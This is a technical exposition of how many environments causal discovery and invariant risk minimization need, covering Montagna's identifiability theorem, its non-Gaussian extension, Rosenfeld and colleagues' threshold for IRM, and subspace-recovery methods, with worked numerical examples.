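The table gives the regression coefficients in both directions when the noise variances change and the equations stay fixed.

| Variance of S₁ | Variance of S₂ | X₂ regressed on X₁ | X₁ regressed on X₂ |
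|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the second row, X₁ has variance 4, X₂ has variance 5, and their covariance is 4, so the backward coefficient is 4/5. A model in which X₂ causes X₁ needs the same coefficient in both environments, but the coefficient is 1/2 in one and 4/5 in the other. This excludes the reversed graph, so E = 2 is enough.

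The environment in the last row does not help. The backward coefficient, σ₁²/(σ₁² + σ₂²), depends only on the ratio of the two noise variances, σ₁² and σ₂². When both variances rise fourfold, the reversed model still fits with the same coefficient, but with more noise in each of its equations.

Moving the mean of S₁ from 0 to 3 doesn't help either. Both slopes stay the same and the backward intercept goes from 0 to 1.5, which the reversed model can explain as a change in the mean of its noise. Invariant causal prediction could use a shift in a parent's mean because it assumes that the target's noise never changes, but a learner that lets every noise term change has to give up this evidence.

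Ghassami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues studied this kind of comparison for linear models in *Learning Causal Structures Using Regression Invariance* (2017). BACKSHIFT, a 2015 method for linear systems by Rothenhäusler, Heinze and colleagues, also recovers graphs from environments whose noise has shifted by unknown amounts. These results left open whether a small, fixed number of environments would be enough for nonlinear equations, which have no single coefficient to compare.

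### Montagna's theorem for nonlinear equations

Francesco Montagna answered this in *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Two auxiliary environments (E = 3) identify the whole graph for any number of variables and for arbitrary smooth, invertible equations. The theorem has these assumptions:

- *Invertible equations.* The function f that turns the noise values into the observed variables is smooth and so is its inverse, so the observed values determine the noise values. There are no hidden common causes.
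- *Gaussian noise.* Every noise term is Gaussian in the base environment.
- *Rescaling of every noise term.* Each auxiliary environment multiplies the variance of every noise term by some factor other than 1 and keeps f fixed. Montagna writes this as multiplying the noise itself by a constant. The proof also needs the mean to stay where it was, so the literal version works only for noise with mean zero.
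- *Faithfulness at one point.* When every noise term is at its mean, each arrow must have a nonzero local effect. The model X₂ := X₁² + S₂ violates this if X₁ has mean 0, because the curve is flat there and small changes in X₁ do nothing to X₂. If X₁ has mean 1, the condition holds.
- *Distinct ratios.* Let v₁ and v₂ be the factors by which the two auxiliary environments multiply the variance of a given noise term. The ratio r = (1/v₂ − 1)/(1/v₁ − 1) must be different for every variable.

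The last condition fails if the second auxiliary environment is a copy of the first, since every ratio is then 1. It also fails if each environment multiplies all the noise variances by one common factor, as in the last row of the table. If the factors are drawn from a continuous distribution, the probability that two ratios are equal is zero.

### How the proof works

The density of the observed variables at a point x equals the density of the noise at the matching point s = f⁻¹(x), times a volume factor for how much f stretches or squeezes space there. Taking the logarithm and differentiating twice with respect to x gives a matrix with three parts:

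JᵀDJ + V + Σₖ (slope of the log-density of Sₖ) × (second derivatives of the k-th component of f⁻¹).

J is the matrix of first derivatives of f⁻¹. Its entry in row i and column j is nonzero on the diagonal and, under the faithfulness assumption, wherever Xⱼ is a parent of Xᵢ. The zeros of J therefore show which arrows are missing from the graph. D holds the second derivatives of the log-density of the noise, and it is diagonal because the noise terms are independent. V comes from the volume factor, which the learner does not know.

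The proof looks at the single point x where every noise term equals its mean. A Gaussian density peaks there, so its slope is zero and the third part vanishes. V depends only on f, which is the same in every environment, so subtracting an auxiliary environment's matrix from that of the base environment cancels it. The two auxiliary environments then give two matrices that the learner can compute from the data:

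H₁ = JᵀΩ₁J and H₂ = JᵀΩ₂J,

where Ω₁ and Ω₂ are diagonal with entries (1/v − 1)/σ², and σ² is the base variance of the noise term.

The product H₁⁻¹H₂ equals J⁻¹(Ω₁⁻¹Ω₂)J. Its eigenvalues are the ratios r, and its eigenvectors are the columns of J⁻¹. If the ratios are all different, the eigenvectors are unique up to order and scale, so any other model that fits the data has the same J up to the order and scale of its rows. Since the graph has no cycles, only one order of the rows leaves no zero on the diagonal. That order determines which entries of J are zero, and those entries determine the graph.

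A learner also has to find the point at which to do this. Montagna shows that, for almost every choice of factors, it is the only point where the first derivatives of the log-densities, subtracted in the same way, sum to zero over the auxiliary environments.

The two-variable model makes a small test case. Let the auxiliary environments multiply the variances of S₁ and S₂ by 4 and 2 in one case and by 2 and 4 in the other. The ratios are 2/3 for X₁ and 3/2 for X₂. Then

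H₁ = [−1.25, 0.5; 0.5, −0.5] and H₂ = [−1.25, 0.75; 0.75, −0.75],

with a semicolon between the rows. The matrix H₁⁻¹H₂ is [2/3, 0; −5/6, 3/2]. Its eigenvector for 2/3 is (1, 1) and its eigenvector for 3/2 is (0, 1). One source of noise moves both variables by equal amounts and the other moves only X₂, which is the pattern that X₁ → X₂ with a coefficient of 1 produces.

### Why a linear model needs one environment fewer

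Subtracting the base environment is necessary only because of V. In a linear model the volume factor is constant, so V is zero, and the second derivatives of f⁻¹ are also zero. The matrix of second derivatives is then JᵀDJ in every environment, including the base one. Two environments give two matrices to compare, so E = 2 is enough if the variance of each noise term changes by a different factor between them. The variance of one noise term may stay the same.

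For a linear Gaussian model, the comparison requires only the covariance matrices. In the example, raising the variance of S₁ to 4 changes the covariance matrix from [1, 1; 1, 2] to [4, 4; 4, 5]. Multiplying the new matrix by the inverse of the old one gives [4, 0; 3, 1]. Its eigenvalues are 4 and 1, the factors by which the two noise variances changed, and its eigenvectors are again (1, 1) and (0, 1).

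The same algebra shows that the small constant number of environments in Montagna's theorem depends on each environment changing every noise term at once and by different amounts. If each auxiliary environment changes the noise of just one variable, that variable gets its own factor and all the others share the factor 1. The comparison then reveals what that variable affects but cannot separate the others from one another. In the worst case, a learner with a linear Gaussian model needs N − 1 such auxiliary environments, so 1,000 variables take E = 1,000. If each environment instead multiplies the variance of a chosen half of the noise terms by the same factor, the binary labels work again and ten auxiliary environments are enough. Montagna's comparison with designed experiments, where the count grows with the number of variables, leaves out this difference in how the environments change the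 noise.

### Synthetic tests of the theorem

Montagna turned the proof into an algorithm and tested it on simulated data with 2,000 observations per environment. In the two-variable tests, X₁ always caused X₂, through a linear equation or one of several nonlinear ones, such as X₂ := S₁² arctan(S₂) + S₂³. With three environments, the average error over 50 runs was close to zero, including for models whose causal direction no method can find from one environment.

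The algorithm did much worse on larger graphs. Its error was the number of arrows that run against the estimated causal order, an ordering of the variables in which causes come before effects. A random order gets half the arrows wrong on average. For linear models with three environments, the algorithm's error was about 75% lower than a random order's with 10 variables, 45% lower with 20 and 30% lower with 50. The 50-variable graphs had 100 arrows, so about 35 of them still ran the wrong way. Montagna calls this accurate inference, which overstates the result. For nonlinear models, the error was 25% to 30% lower with five variables and five arrows, but with ten variables the algorithm did no better than chance.

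These results don't contradict the theorem, which assumes unlimited data. The algorithm has to estimate second derivatives of a high-dimensional density, which is hard with a few thousand observations. It probably also matters that with 50 variables some of the ratios are bound to be close together, which makes their eigenvectors easy to confuse. Using six or nine environments instead of three brought no clear improvement. Montagna takes this as support for the claim that three are enough, but estimation error could produce the same pattern.

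### Dropping the Gaussian assumption

*Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle*, a May 2026 preprint by Montagna and Francesco Locatello, keeps E = 3 and allows the noise to have any positive density. The environments may change the noise distributions in almost any way, and the proof uses first derivatives instead of second derivatives.

The learner looks for a sink, a variable with no effects. For each variable Xᵢ, it takes the derivative of the log-density with respect to Xᵢ in the base environment and subtracts the same derivative in an auxiliary environment. This cancels the volume factor, as before. If Xᵢ is a sink, the difference is a term that depends only on its own noise Sᵢ, times an unknown factor from f. That factor is the same for both auxiliary environments, so dividing one difference by the other removes it. The resulting ratio Rᵢ depends only on Sᵢ, so it is independent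 of all the other variables. If Xᵢ has effects, their noise also enters Rᵢ, and Rᵢ is no longer independent of them.

In the example with factors 4 and 2, then 2 and 4, R₂ is always 2/3, and a constant is independent of everything. R₁ is (3S₁ − 2S₂)/(2S₁ − 3S₂), which equals 1 when X₂ = S₁ + S₂ is zero. At any other value of X₂ it varies. R₁ therefore depends on X₂, so X₂ is a sink and X₁ is not.

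The learner removes the sink and repeats the test on the remaining variables until it has a complete causal order. Standard independence tests then determine which arrows exist. In this argument, the base environment cancels the volume factor, and the two auxiliary environments together cancel the factor from f.

The preprint still assumes invertible equations, no cycles, no hidden common causes, no selection bias and enough variation between environments. In the linear Gaussian example with two variables, the variation requirement is again the distinct-ratio condition. The faithfulness assumption is broader than in the earlier theorem because it covers the ratios Rᵢ as well as the variables. The proof assumes that if another variable's noise enters Rᵢ, it creates a statistical dependence. Montagna and Locatello say exceptions are vanishingly rare, and give a short argument for the linear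 Gaussian case with two variables.

They also claim that the same three environments identify the equations themselves, up to a relabelling of each noise term. Suppose two models with the same causal order both fit the data. In each, the first variable depends only on its own noise, so the two versions of that noise are invertible functions of each other. For a later variable, the second model's noise could depend on several of the first model's noise terms. But it must be independent of the earlier ones and must always increase or always decrease with the variable's own noise. Only one increasing function turns a given distribution into another, so the earlier noise terms cannot affect it, and the second model's noise is a relabelling of the first's. The argument also requires the set of possible noise values to be connected, so that the direction of the relation cannot flip between separate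 regions.

A relabelling does not affect counterfactuals, the answers to questions about what would have happened in a particular case. Suppose X₂ := X₁ + S₂, and someone observes X₁ = 2 and X₂ = 5. Then S₂ was 3, and X₂ would have been 3 if X₁ had been 0. If the model instead stores the noise as T = S₂³, the equation becomes X₂ := X₁ + ∛T. The same observation gives T = 27, and X₂ would still have been 3 if X₁ had been 0.

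This proof uses the environments only to find the causal order. Once the order is known, the rest of the proof relies on invertibility and the absence of hidden causes, and the preprint attributes most of the strength of its conclusion to such structural assumptions. Without acyclicity, the task is nonlinear independent component analysis, the recovery of hidden independent sources from a mixture. Known general results for that task require more environments as the number of sources grows.

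The experiments used 3 to 20 variables, with linear equations and random neural networks as the mechanisms. With three environments of 3,000 observations each, the share of arrows that ran against the estimated order was about 0.1 for 3 variables and 0.3 for 20, compared with 0.5 for a random order. Four established methods did no better than random, but they were built for data from a single environment and for narrower classes of equations, so the comparison is mostly evidence that one environment is not enough. All the simulated noise was Gaussian, so the experiments did not test the main advance over the earlier theorem, which is that the noise need not be Gaussian.

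### When the assumptions fail

**Hidden causes.** Suppose that neither variable causes the other and both depend on a hidden variable H, with X₁ := H + S₁ and X₂ := H + S₂, where H, S₁ and S₂ are independent and have variance 1. A second environment raises the variance of S₁ from 1 to 3. The coefficient of X₂ on X₁ falls from 1/2 to 1/4, while the coefficient of X₁ on X₂ stays at 1/2. A learner that assumes no hidden causes will conclude that X₂ causes X₁, and that model fits both environments exactly. If a third environment also changes the noise of X₂, both coefficients change and neither arrow fits, so the learner can at least detect that something is wrong.

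For nonlinear equations, Montagna shows that his proof cannot be extended to allow hidden causes. With hidden causes, there are more noise terms than observed variables, so f has no inverse, and the matrices Ω₁ and Ω₂ are no longer diagonal. In linear models, the covariances still carry some information about the graph.

**Shifting mechanisms.** Suppose that in the second environment the effect of X₁ on X₂ drops from 1 to 1/2, while the noise variances become 4 and 3. The forward coefficient changes but the backward one stays at 1/2, so the invariance rule gives the wrong direction. This requires a coincidence, because a change of mechanism usually alters both coefficients, and then neither direction fits.

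Some methods allow mechanisms to change as long as few change at once. Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022) proved that such a method recovers the graph with a probability that increases with the number of environments. According to Montagna and Locatello, it guarantees full identification only as the number of environments goes to infinity.

**Non-Gaussian noise.** The earlier theorem can still hold without Gaussian noise if every noise density has a point of zero slope that does not move when the environment changes. An exponential distribution has no such point. In two-variable tests with gamma-distributed noise, Montagna's algorithm generally failed when the density had no peak. When the density had a peak that moved with the rescaling, which still violates the theorem's condition, the algorithm found the causal direction about 80% of the time in most settings once it had more environments.

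The assumption that every noise term changes between environments is probably the hardest to meet with real data. Montagna and Locatello illustrate their framework with a 1994 study by David Card and Alan Krueger, who compared employment in New Jersey, which raised its minimum wage, with employment in Pennsylvania, which did not. The study has two environments and one deliberate change, and Card and Krueger took the direction of causation as given. Finding the direction from the data would take a third environment and a change in every noise term. The preprint shows that a learner can detect from the data when some noise terms have not changed, but it leaves open how much of the graph is still identifiable in that case. Neither paper tests its algorithm on real data.

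## Invariant risk minimization with linear features: one more environment than there are unstable dimensions

The theorems on whole graphs assume that the learner observes every variable. With images it observes only pixels, and no subset of the pixels isolates the object. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) therefore looks for a function of the inputs whose relation to Y is stable. In the linear case, the number of environments it needs depends on how many dimensions the environmental features have.

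### The objective and its penalty

IRM splits the predictor into two parts. A representation Φ turns the input into features, and a classifier w turns the features into a prediction. R^e(w∘Φ) is the average error of the combined predictor in environment e. The objective is to

minimise Σ_e R^e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to: w minimises R^e(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄, in every training environment e.

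The first line favours representations that predict well. The constraint rules out any representation for which a different classifier would do better in some environment.

Solving this exactly is hard, because checking the constraint means solving a separate optimisation problem in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use an approximation called IRMv1:

minimise Σ_e [ R^e(Φ) + λ ‖∇_{w | w=1.0} R^e(w·Φ)‖² ] over Φ.

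- R^e(Φ) is the error in environment e. Here Φ is the entire predictor and outputs the prediction itself.
- w is now a single number, fixed at 1.0, that multiplies the prediction. Nobody trains it.
- The gradient ∇ measures how fast the error in environment e would change if w moved away from 1.0. It is zero when rescaling the predictions would not help in that environment.
- λ sets how heavily the penalty counts against the error. As λ grows, the solutions approach those of the constrained problem with a linear classifier.

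In the chain X₁ → Y → X₂ with environments σ² = 10 and σ² = 20, the rule that predicts 0.96X₂ has a gradient of 0.31 in the first environment, where slightly smaller predictions would be better, and −1.23 in the second, where larger ones would be. The squared gradients sum to 1.60. The rule that predicts X₁ has a gradient of zero in both environments, but its total squared error is 30, compared with 1.94 for 0.96X₂. The IRMv1 objective is therefore lower for X₁ only if λ is above about 17.5.

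Arjovsky and colleagues arrived at their penalty after two failed attempts. They first tried the distance between w and the best classifier in each environment. In the chain, this distance jumps at the correct representation, which gives X₂ no weight, and shrinks towards zero as the weight on X₂ grows, so an optimiser would move in the wrong direction. They then measured how badly w violates the equations for a least-squares fit, which removes the jump. But shrinking Φ and enlarging w to match still drives this penalty to zero without changing the predictions, so they fixed w to prevent it.

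A single number is enough for linear predictors. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that a rule v, meaning the prediction vᵀX, satisfies the IRM constraint for some linear Φ exactly when vᵀ∇R^e(v) = 0 in every environment. This is one equation per environment. For a rule v₁X₁ + v₂X₂ in the chain, it becomes

v₁² + 2v₁v₂ + 2v₂² − v₁ − 2v₂ + v₂²/σ² = 0.

Only the last term depends on the environment, so the equation can hold for both σ² = 10 and σ² = 20 only if v₂ = 0, and then v₁ must be 0 or 1. With two environments, the only rules left are therefore the one that always predicts zero and the causal rule, and the causal rule is selected because it has lower error.

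With squared error, each of these equations describes an ellipsoid in the space of rules, and the solutions lie where the ellipsoids intersect. The rule that always predicts zero lies on every ellipsoid. The intersection can have several separate pieces, so the result of training can depend on the starting point.

### How many environments the original theorem requires

The theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues assumes that Y = Z₁·γ + ε, where ε has mean zero and is independent of Z₁. The learner observes X = S(Z₁, Z₂), a linear mixture of Z₁ and a second variable Z₂, whose correlations with Z₁ and ε may be arbitrary and may change between environments. Some linear map must recover Z₁ from X. The theorem does not require Gaussian data or a causal graph.

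Let d be the dimension of X and r the rank of Φ, which is the number of independent features the representation keeps. The theorem assumes that the training environments are in "linear general position of degree r". This means that there are more than d − r + d/r of them and that, for every nonzero vector x, the vectors

E[XXᵀ]x − E[Xε],

one from each environment, span more than d − r dimensions. If a representation of rank r then satisfies the IRM constraint in the training environments, it satisfies it in all environments. (The theorem's own wording is "at least" d − r + d/r, but its definition of general position requires more.)

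| d | r | d − r + d/r | Smallest E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| 10 | 1 | 19 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1,090 | 1,091 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 502 | 503 |

To prove this, suppose the learned rule differs from the true one by a nonzero vector x. For each environment, the IRM constraint forces the vector above into the set of directions that Φ discards. That set has d − r dimensions, but by assumption the vectors span more than that, so x must be zero. Arjovsky and colleagues say that each new environment removes one degree of freedom from the space of invariant solutions. A representation that keeps more features discards fewer directions, so it needs fewer environments.

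This argument alone would suggest d − r + 1 environments. More are needed because the condition has to hold for every x at once, and the d entries of x could be chosen to make the vectors fit into d − r dimensions. Fitting E vectors into d − r dimensions imposes r(E − d + r) independent constraints. If that number exceeds d, no choice of x can satisfy them all, except for a set of environments with probability zero. Rearranging gives E > d − r + d/r.

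### A model with a sharp threshold

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, replaced this count with a simpler one and added a lower bound. In their model the label y is +1 with probability η and −1 otherwise. The learner sees a mixture of two groups of Gaussian features:

- the invariant features z_c, with d_c dimensions, mean y·μ_c and variance σ_c², all the same in every environment;
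- the environmental features z_e, with d_e dimensions, mean y·μ_e and variance σ_e², where μ_e and σ_e² depend on the environment.

The mixture is linear and loses no information, and the learner has unlimited data from each environment. The goal is to find the best predictor that uses only z_c, which Rosenfeld and colleagues call the optimal invariant predictor. Its coefficients are 2μ_c/σ_c².

The model is written as if the label caused the features. A model in which z_c causes the label fits the same distribution, so the data cannot distinguish the two. The theorem therefore identifies the group of invariant features, which may be causes of the label or effects of it.

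The theorem has two parts:

- If E > d_e and the environments are not degenerate, every linear representation that satisfies the IRM constraint with a nonzero classifier ignores z_e completely. Its classifier is then optimal in every possible environment.
- If E ≤ d_e and the means μ_e are linearly independent, some representation that uses z_e satisfies the constraint, and its risk is strictly lower than that of the optimal invariant predictor.

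The second part is more damaging because, below the threshold, IRM's objective favours a predictor that uses the environmental features.

### Two environments and two environmental features

Suppose d_e = 2. In the first environment z_e has mean (1, 0) and variance 1, and in the second it has mean (0, 1) and variance 4. For a single Gaussian score, the best coefficient for predicting the label is twice the mean divided by the variance. The table gives this coefficient for three possible scores in these two environments and in a third with mean (1, 1) and variance 1.

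| Score | Mean (1, 0), variance 1 | Mean (0, 1), variance 4 | Mean (1, 1), variance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| first feature | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| second feature | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| features combined with weights (1, 4)/√17 | 0.485 | 0.485 | 2.425 |

Each feature on its own has an unstable relation to the label. The combination in the last row, however, has the same coefficient in the first two environments, because its mean and variance both quadruple from the first to the second (from 0.243 and 1 to 0.970 and 4). With only those two environments, IRM's invariance constraint does not exclude this combination.

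Suppose there is also one invariant feature with mean 1 and variance 1, and the two labels are equally common. The invariant feature alone gives an error rate of 15.9%. Adding the combined score lowers this to 15.2% in the first environment and 13.3% in the second, so IRM adds it. If a later environment has mean (0, −5) and variance 4, the error rises to 56%, which is worse than guessing, while the invariant feature alone would still have an error of 15.9%.

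The third environment excludes the combination, since its coefficient there is 2.425.

### Counting equations

The general construction of Rosenfeld and colleagues looks for a direction p in the space of environmental features and a number μ̃ such that

pᵀμ_e = σ_e² μ̃ in every training environment.

The score pᵀz_e then has coefficient 2μ̃ in every environment. This gives E equations in d_e + 1 unknowns, the d_e entries of p and μ̃. With E ≤ d_e there are fewer equations than unknowns, so a nonzero solution exists. With E = d_e + 1, the only solution for typical environments has p = 0, which is why the threshold is d_e + 1.

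If the variance is the same in every environment, the equations require all the means μ_e to lie on one flat surface (a line if d_e = 2, a plane if d_e = 3). The strength of the surviving score is proportional to that surface's distance from the origin. When d_e = 2, two typical means lie on a line that misses the origin, but three typical means do not lie on a common line.

The threshold is slightly too low when the variances differ. The equations above cover scores made only of environmental features, but a score can also mix z_c with z_e, which adds one more unknown. Rosenfeld and colleagues handle mixtures with a second non-degeneracy condition, which requires a certain ratio of variances and means to differ between at least two environments. When E is exactly d_e + 1, this ratio is always the same in every environment, so the condition cannot hold. Their proof therefore covers only E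 ≥ d_e + 2.

The gap matters in some cases. Suppose there is one invariant feature z_c with mean 1 and variance 1, and one environmental feature z_e with mean 2 and variance 1 in the first environment, and mean 3 and variance 3 in the second. Here d_e = 1 and E = 2, so IRM should succeed according to the theorem as stated. But the score 3z_c + z_e has mean 5 and variance 10 in the first environment, and mean 6 and variance 12 in the second, so the best coefficient on it is 1 in both. With equally common labels, its error rates are 5.7% and 4.2%, compared with 15.9% for z_c alone, so IRM would choose it. Adding a typical third environment would rule this score out.

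In other cases, d_e + 1 environments are enough. If the variances are all equal, no mixture survives at d_e + 1. In the example with two environmental features, any mixture that survives the third environment predicts worse than the invariant features do, so IRM would not choose it. The safe rule is to use two more environments than environmental dimensions, though one more is often enough.

### Tests of the threshold

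Rosenfeld and colleagues simulated their model with d_c = 3 and d_e = 6. The invariant features allowed 71.9% accuracy, while the environmental ones allowed 99.8% as long as their relation to the label held. With up to six environments, IRM performed about as well as ordinary training on the pooled data, and it failed badly when the researchers reversed the environmental means at test time. With more than six, it did much better on the reversed data. In a few runs it found the invariant solution with exactly six, perhaps because the bad solution is then a single point that an optimiser can easily miss. The same explanation would apply to the surviving mixtures at d_e + 1.

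Training was unstable, and IRM often collapsed to the ordinary solution without careful tuning of λ and the learning rate. The experiment used one setting that worked reasonably well in all five runs, so it shows that a well-tuned IRM can follow the theory but is weaker evidence of what an untuned one would do. Xiao and Madhyastha (2021), in *A call for better unit testing for invariant risk minimisation*, also found that IRMv1 can be unstable under small changes to the optimal regressor and has problems with scaling.

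Aubin, Słowik and colleagues, including three of IRM's inventors, tested IRMv1 on six small linear problems in *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021), with five invariant and five environmental dimensions. One problem has the same structure as the model above, with equal variances and environmental means drawn at random for each environment. With three environments, IRMv1's error was 48% to 49%, about the same as guessing. As the number of environments rose from two to ten, its error came close to the best achievable at around six, which is d_e + 1. Rotating the inputs to mix the invariant and environmental features made no difference.

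Another of the six problems shows that IRMv1 may fail in practice even with enough environments. The problem imitates the cows and camels example, with animal features a hundred times smaller than the background features. IRMv1 did slightly worse than ordinary training on it, even with more environments. Using the small features requires very large weights, which gradient descent is slow to reach.

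### When environmental features win on their own

Below the threshold, a surviving score might carry only a little environmental information, and the resulting predictor would then be close to the invariant one. A second theorem of Rosenfeld and colleagues shows that this is not guaranteed. If E ≤ d_e and the means are linearly independent, there is a predictor that satisfies the IRM constraint, uses only environmental features, and makes fewer errors than the optimal invariant predictor in every environment where

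σ_e μ̃ > ‖μ_c‖/σ_c,

provided the labels are not too unbalanced. The left side is the strength of the surviving environmental score, measured as its mean divided by its standard deviation. The right side is the strength of the invariant features combined.

The left side depends on the positions of all the means, so Rosenfeld and colleagues estimated it by simulation, with randomly drawn means. When σ_e² = 1, it was close to √(d_e − E). If the entries of μ_c are also drawn at random, the right side is about √d_c, so a purely environmental predictor outperforms the invariant one until E reaches roughly d_e − d_c. By this approximation, with 100 environmental dimensions, 10 invariant dimensions and 20 environments, the environmental score has strength 8.9, compared with 3.2 for the invariant features. The two would be equal at about 90 environments.

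The IRM solution can therefore depend mostly on features that won't predict reliably in new environments, even when there are dozens of training environments. It wouldn't use those features alone, because a predictor that used both groups would do even better.

### What is wrong with the original count

Rosenfeld and colleagues made four criticisms of the earlier theorem:

1. It applies to a representation of a given rank, but nothing in the IRM objective controls the rank. The theorem therefore motivates the objective without guaranteeing anything about its solution.
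2. The count grows with the dimension of the input. Images have an enormous number of pixels even if only a few factors determine them.
3. Even when the input has no spare dimensions, so that d = d_c + d_e, the count is higher than theirs. With five dimensions of each kind, it is the first row of the earlier table, which gives 8 environments, compared with 6 (or 7, for the proof to hold).
4. There is no lower bound, so the theorem leaves open what happens when there are fewer environments.

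The first and fourth objections are the serious ones. The second matters less in the linear setting, because a learner with unlimited data can first find the subspace that the inputs occupy and drop the other dimensions. It is still a fair objection to the theorem as written. The theorem's claim that almost all environments are in general position is about the set of all possible matrices E[XXᵀ]. Matrices from inputs confined to a subspace have probability zero in that set, so the claim doesn't guarantee anything for them.

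Arjovsky and colleagues called their theorem pessimistic and noted that two environments were often enough in their experiments. In one simulation, X₁ and X₂ had ten dimensions each. Some of its eight versions mixed X₁ and X₂ together, and some included a hidden variable that affected everything. The theorem would require 13 environments for a representation of rank 10. With three environments, IRMv1 estimated the weights more accurately than pooled regression and invariant causal prediction in all eight versions. They also reported success with two environments on coloured images of digits.

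These results are consistent with the lower bound, even though E = 3 is far below 11, because the environments differ in another way. In the chain, the environment-dependent term was v₂²/σ². If X₂ has ten dimensions, the term becomes the sum of ten squares divided by σ². Invariance across two environments forces that sum to zero, which requires every square to be zero, so a single comparison removes all ten dimensions. This explains why IRMv1 came close to the best achievable error with only three environments when Aubin and colleagues tested a version of the chain with five effects.

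In the model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, by contrast, the relation between the label Y and each environmental feature changes separately and can change sign. Positive and negative changes can cancel, so each environment contributes one ordinary equation and removes one dimension. Both models are linear and have environmental features that are effects of Y, but this one needs d_e + 1 environments and the other needs two because their environments alter those features differently.

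The chain doesn't even satisfy linear general position of degree 1. For x = (1, 0), the vectors in the definition are (σ², 0), which point the same way for every value of σ². The original condition is sufficient but far from necessary.

### Are real environments generic?

Both theorems exclude degenerate environments, on the grounds that these have probability zero if the environments' parameters come from a continuous distribution. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) accepts this description of linear general position, and *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) adds that it can hold even when every variable is bounded.

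This is a weak reassurance for two reasons. The first is that, with finite data, an environment that is close to useless is also a problem. In the example with two environmental features, a third environment with mean (1, 1) would be useless if its variance were 5 instead of 1, because the combined score would again have a coefficient of 0.485. A variance of exactly 5 has probability zero, but a variance of 4.8 gives a coefficient of 0.505, which only a very large sample could distinguish from 0.485. In simulations where all the variables are observed, Zhang and colleagues likewise found that invariance methods recover the right variables more often when the environments differ more strongly.

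The second reason is that real environments are not random draws. Their conditions often change together because they have the same cause. *SplitJEPA* (2026) gives the example of a robot whose camera viewpoint and lighting always change in a fixed linear combination. Some other combination of the two then never changes, and a learner cannot distinguish it from a truly invariant feature, even with more environments of the same kind.

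Mixing the data from existing environments in new proportions doesn't add a constraint either. The IRM condition for a mixture is a weighted average of the conditions for its components, so any predictor that satisfies those also satisfies the new one. E must therefore count only environments whose conditions don't already follow from the others'.

### Is E greater than d_e realistic?

Rosenfeld and colleagues expect the number of environments in complex data to be smaller than d_c, and d_c to be much smaller than d_e. They call the case E > d_e "perhaps unlikely". For example, if each country is an environment, a collection of photographs from five countries has E = 5, but the backgrounds vary in colour, texture, lighting, weather, season and much else. Treating each photographer as an environment would raise E but leave fewer pictures in each environment.

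Fewer than d_e + 1 environments may be enough. If the environmental means in all the training environments lie in a space of only k dimensions, the features outside that space carry no information about the label, and including them would only add noise. With equal variances, k + 1 typical environments are enough for the lowest-risk solution to be the invariant one. For example, if a thousand background features all depend on three underlying factors through a fixed linear relation, four environments could be enough.

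An analyst can't count the unstable dimensions without knowing which features are environmental, which is what the method is meant to find out. A learner also can't detect from training that it has too few environments, because the predictor it returns satisfies the constraint in every training environment and has lower error than the correct predictor. In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026), one of IRM's inventors, calls the problem "doubly underspecified" because the learner sees only some of the possible environments and only finitely many examples from each. He also cites the philosopher of science Federica Russo, who wrote that there is no "golden recipe" for choosing environments.

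The lower bound applies to IRM's objective and to close relatives, such as a penalty on differences in error between environments. Some algorithms need far fewer environments because they use information in the same data that IRM ignores. The bound also assumes a linear mixture. For nonlinear mixtures, Rosenfeld and colleagues show that counting degrees of freedom doesn't work at all.

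## Methods that need fewer environments for the same linear problem

IRM needs more environments than there are environmental dimensions because its constraint uses only part of the information in the data. In the earlier example with two environmental features, IRM accepted a combined score whose mean and variance both quadrupled between the two environments, because the ratio of mean to variance, which sets the best coefficient, stayed the same. A learner that compared the variances could have rejected the score, since its variance was 1 in one environment and 4 in the other.

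Comparing whole covariance matrices removes every such score at once. Among examples with label +1, the invariant feature z_c has variance 1 in both environments, while the environmental features z₁ and z₂ have variance 1 in the first and 4 in the second. Subtracting the first covariance matrix from the second gives diagonal entries of 0 for z_c and 3 for each of z₁ and z₂.

The comparison also works when the learner sees only a mixture of the features. Suppose the inputs are x₁ = z_c + z₁, x₂ = z₁ + z₂ and x₃ = z₂. The difference between the two covariance matrices is [3, 3, 0; 3, 6, 3; 0, 3, 3], which has eigenvalues 0, 3 and 9. The eigenvector for 0 is (1, −1, 1), which gives x₁ − x₂ + x₃ = z_c. Two environments are enough to recover the invariant feature here, while IRM needed three.

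### Recovering the invariant subspace

In *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) turned this idea into two algorithms for the Gaussian model of Rosenfeld and colleagues. Both look for the input directions that carry only invariant features, then fit an ordinary linear classifier along them.

The first algorithm, ISR-Mean, uses averages:

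1. In each environment, average the inputs that have label +1.
2. Find the directions in which these E averages vary, using principal component analysis.
3. Keep the d_c directions in which they vary least.
4. Project all the training data onto those directions and fit a classifier to the pooled result.

The invariant features contribute the same amount to every average, so the averages differ only because of the environmental features. E averages give at most E − 1 independent differences, and each reveals one environmental direction. ISR-Mean therefore needs d_e + 1 environments, and their environmental means must not all lie on one lower-dimensional flat surface. With only the two environments of the example, z₁ + z₂ averages 1 in both, so ISR-Mean does not remove it. Adding the third environment, with mean (1, 1), removes it because z₁ + z₂ averages 2 there.

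ISR-Mean needs the same number of environments as IRM but makes no assumption about the variances. It also has no bad local solutions.

The second algorithm, ISR-Cov, uses covariance matrices instead of averages. It computes the covariance of the inputs with label +1 in each environment, picks two environments where these matrices differ, and subtracts one matrix from the other. It then keeps the d_c eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are closest to zero and fits a classifier as before. In the Gaussian model the difference is (σ₁² − σ₂²)BBᵀ, which is zero exactly along the invariant directions. Here σ₁² and σ₂² are the environmental variances in the two environments, and B is the matrix that mixes the environmental features into the input.

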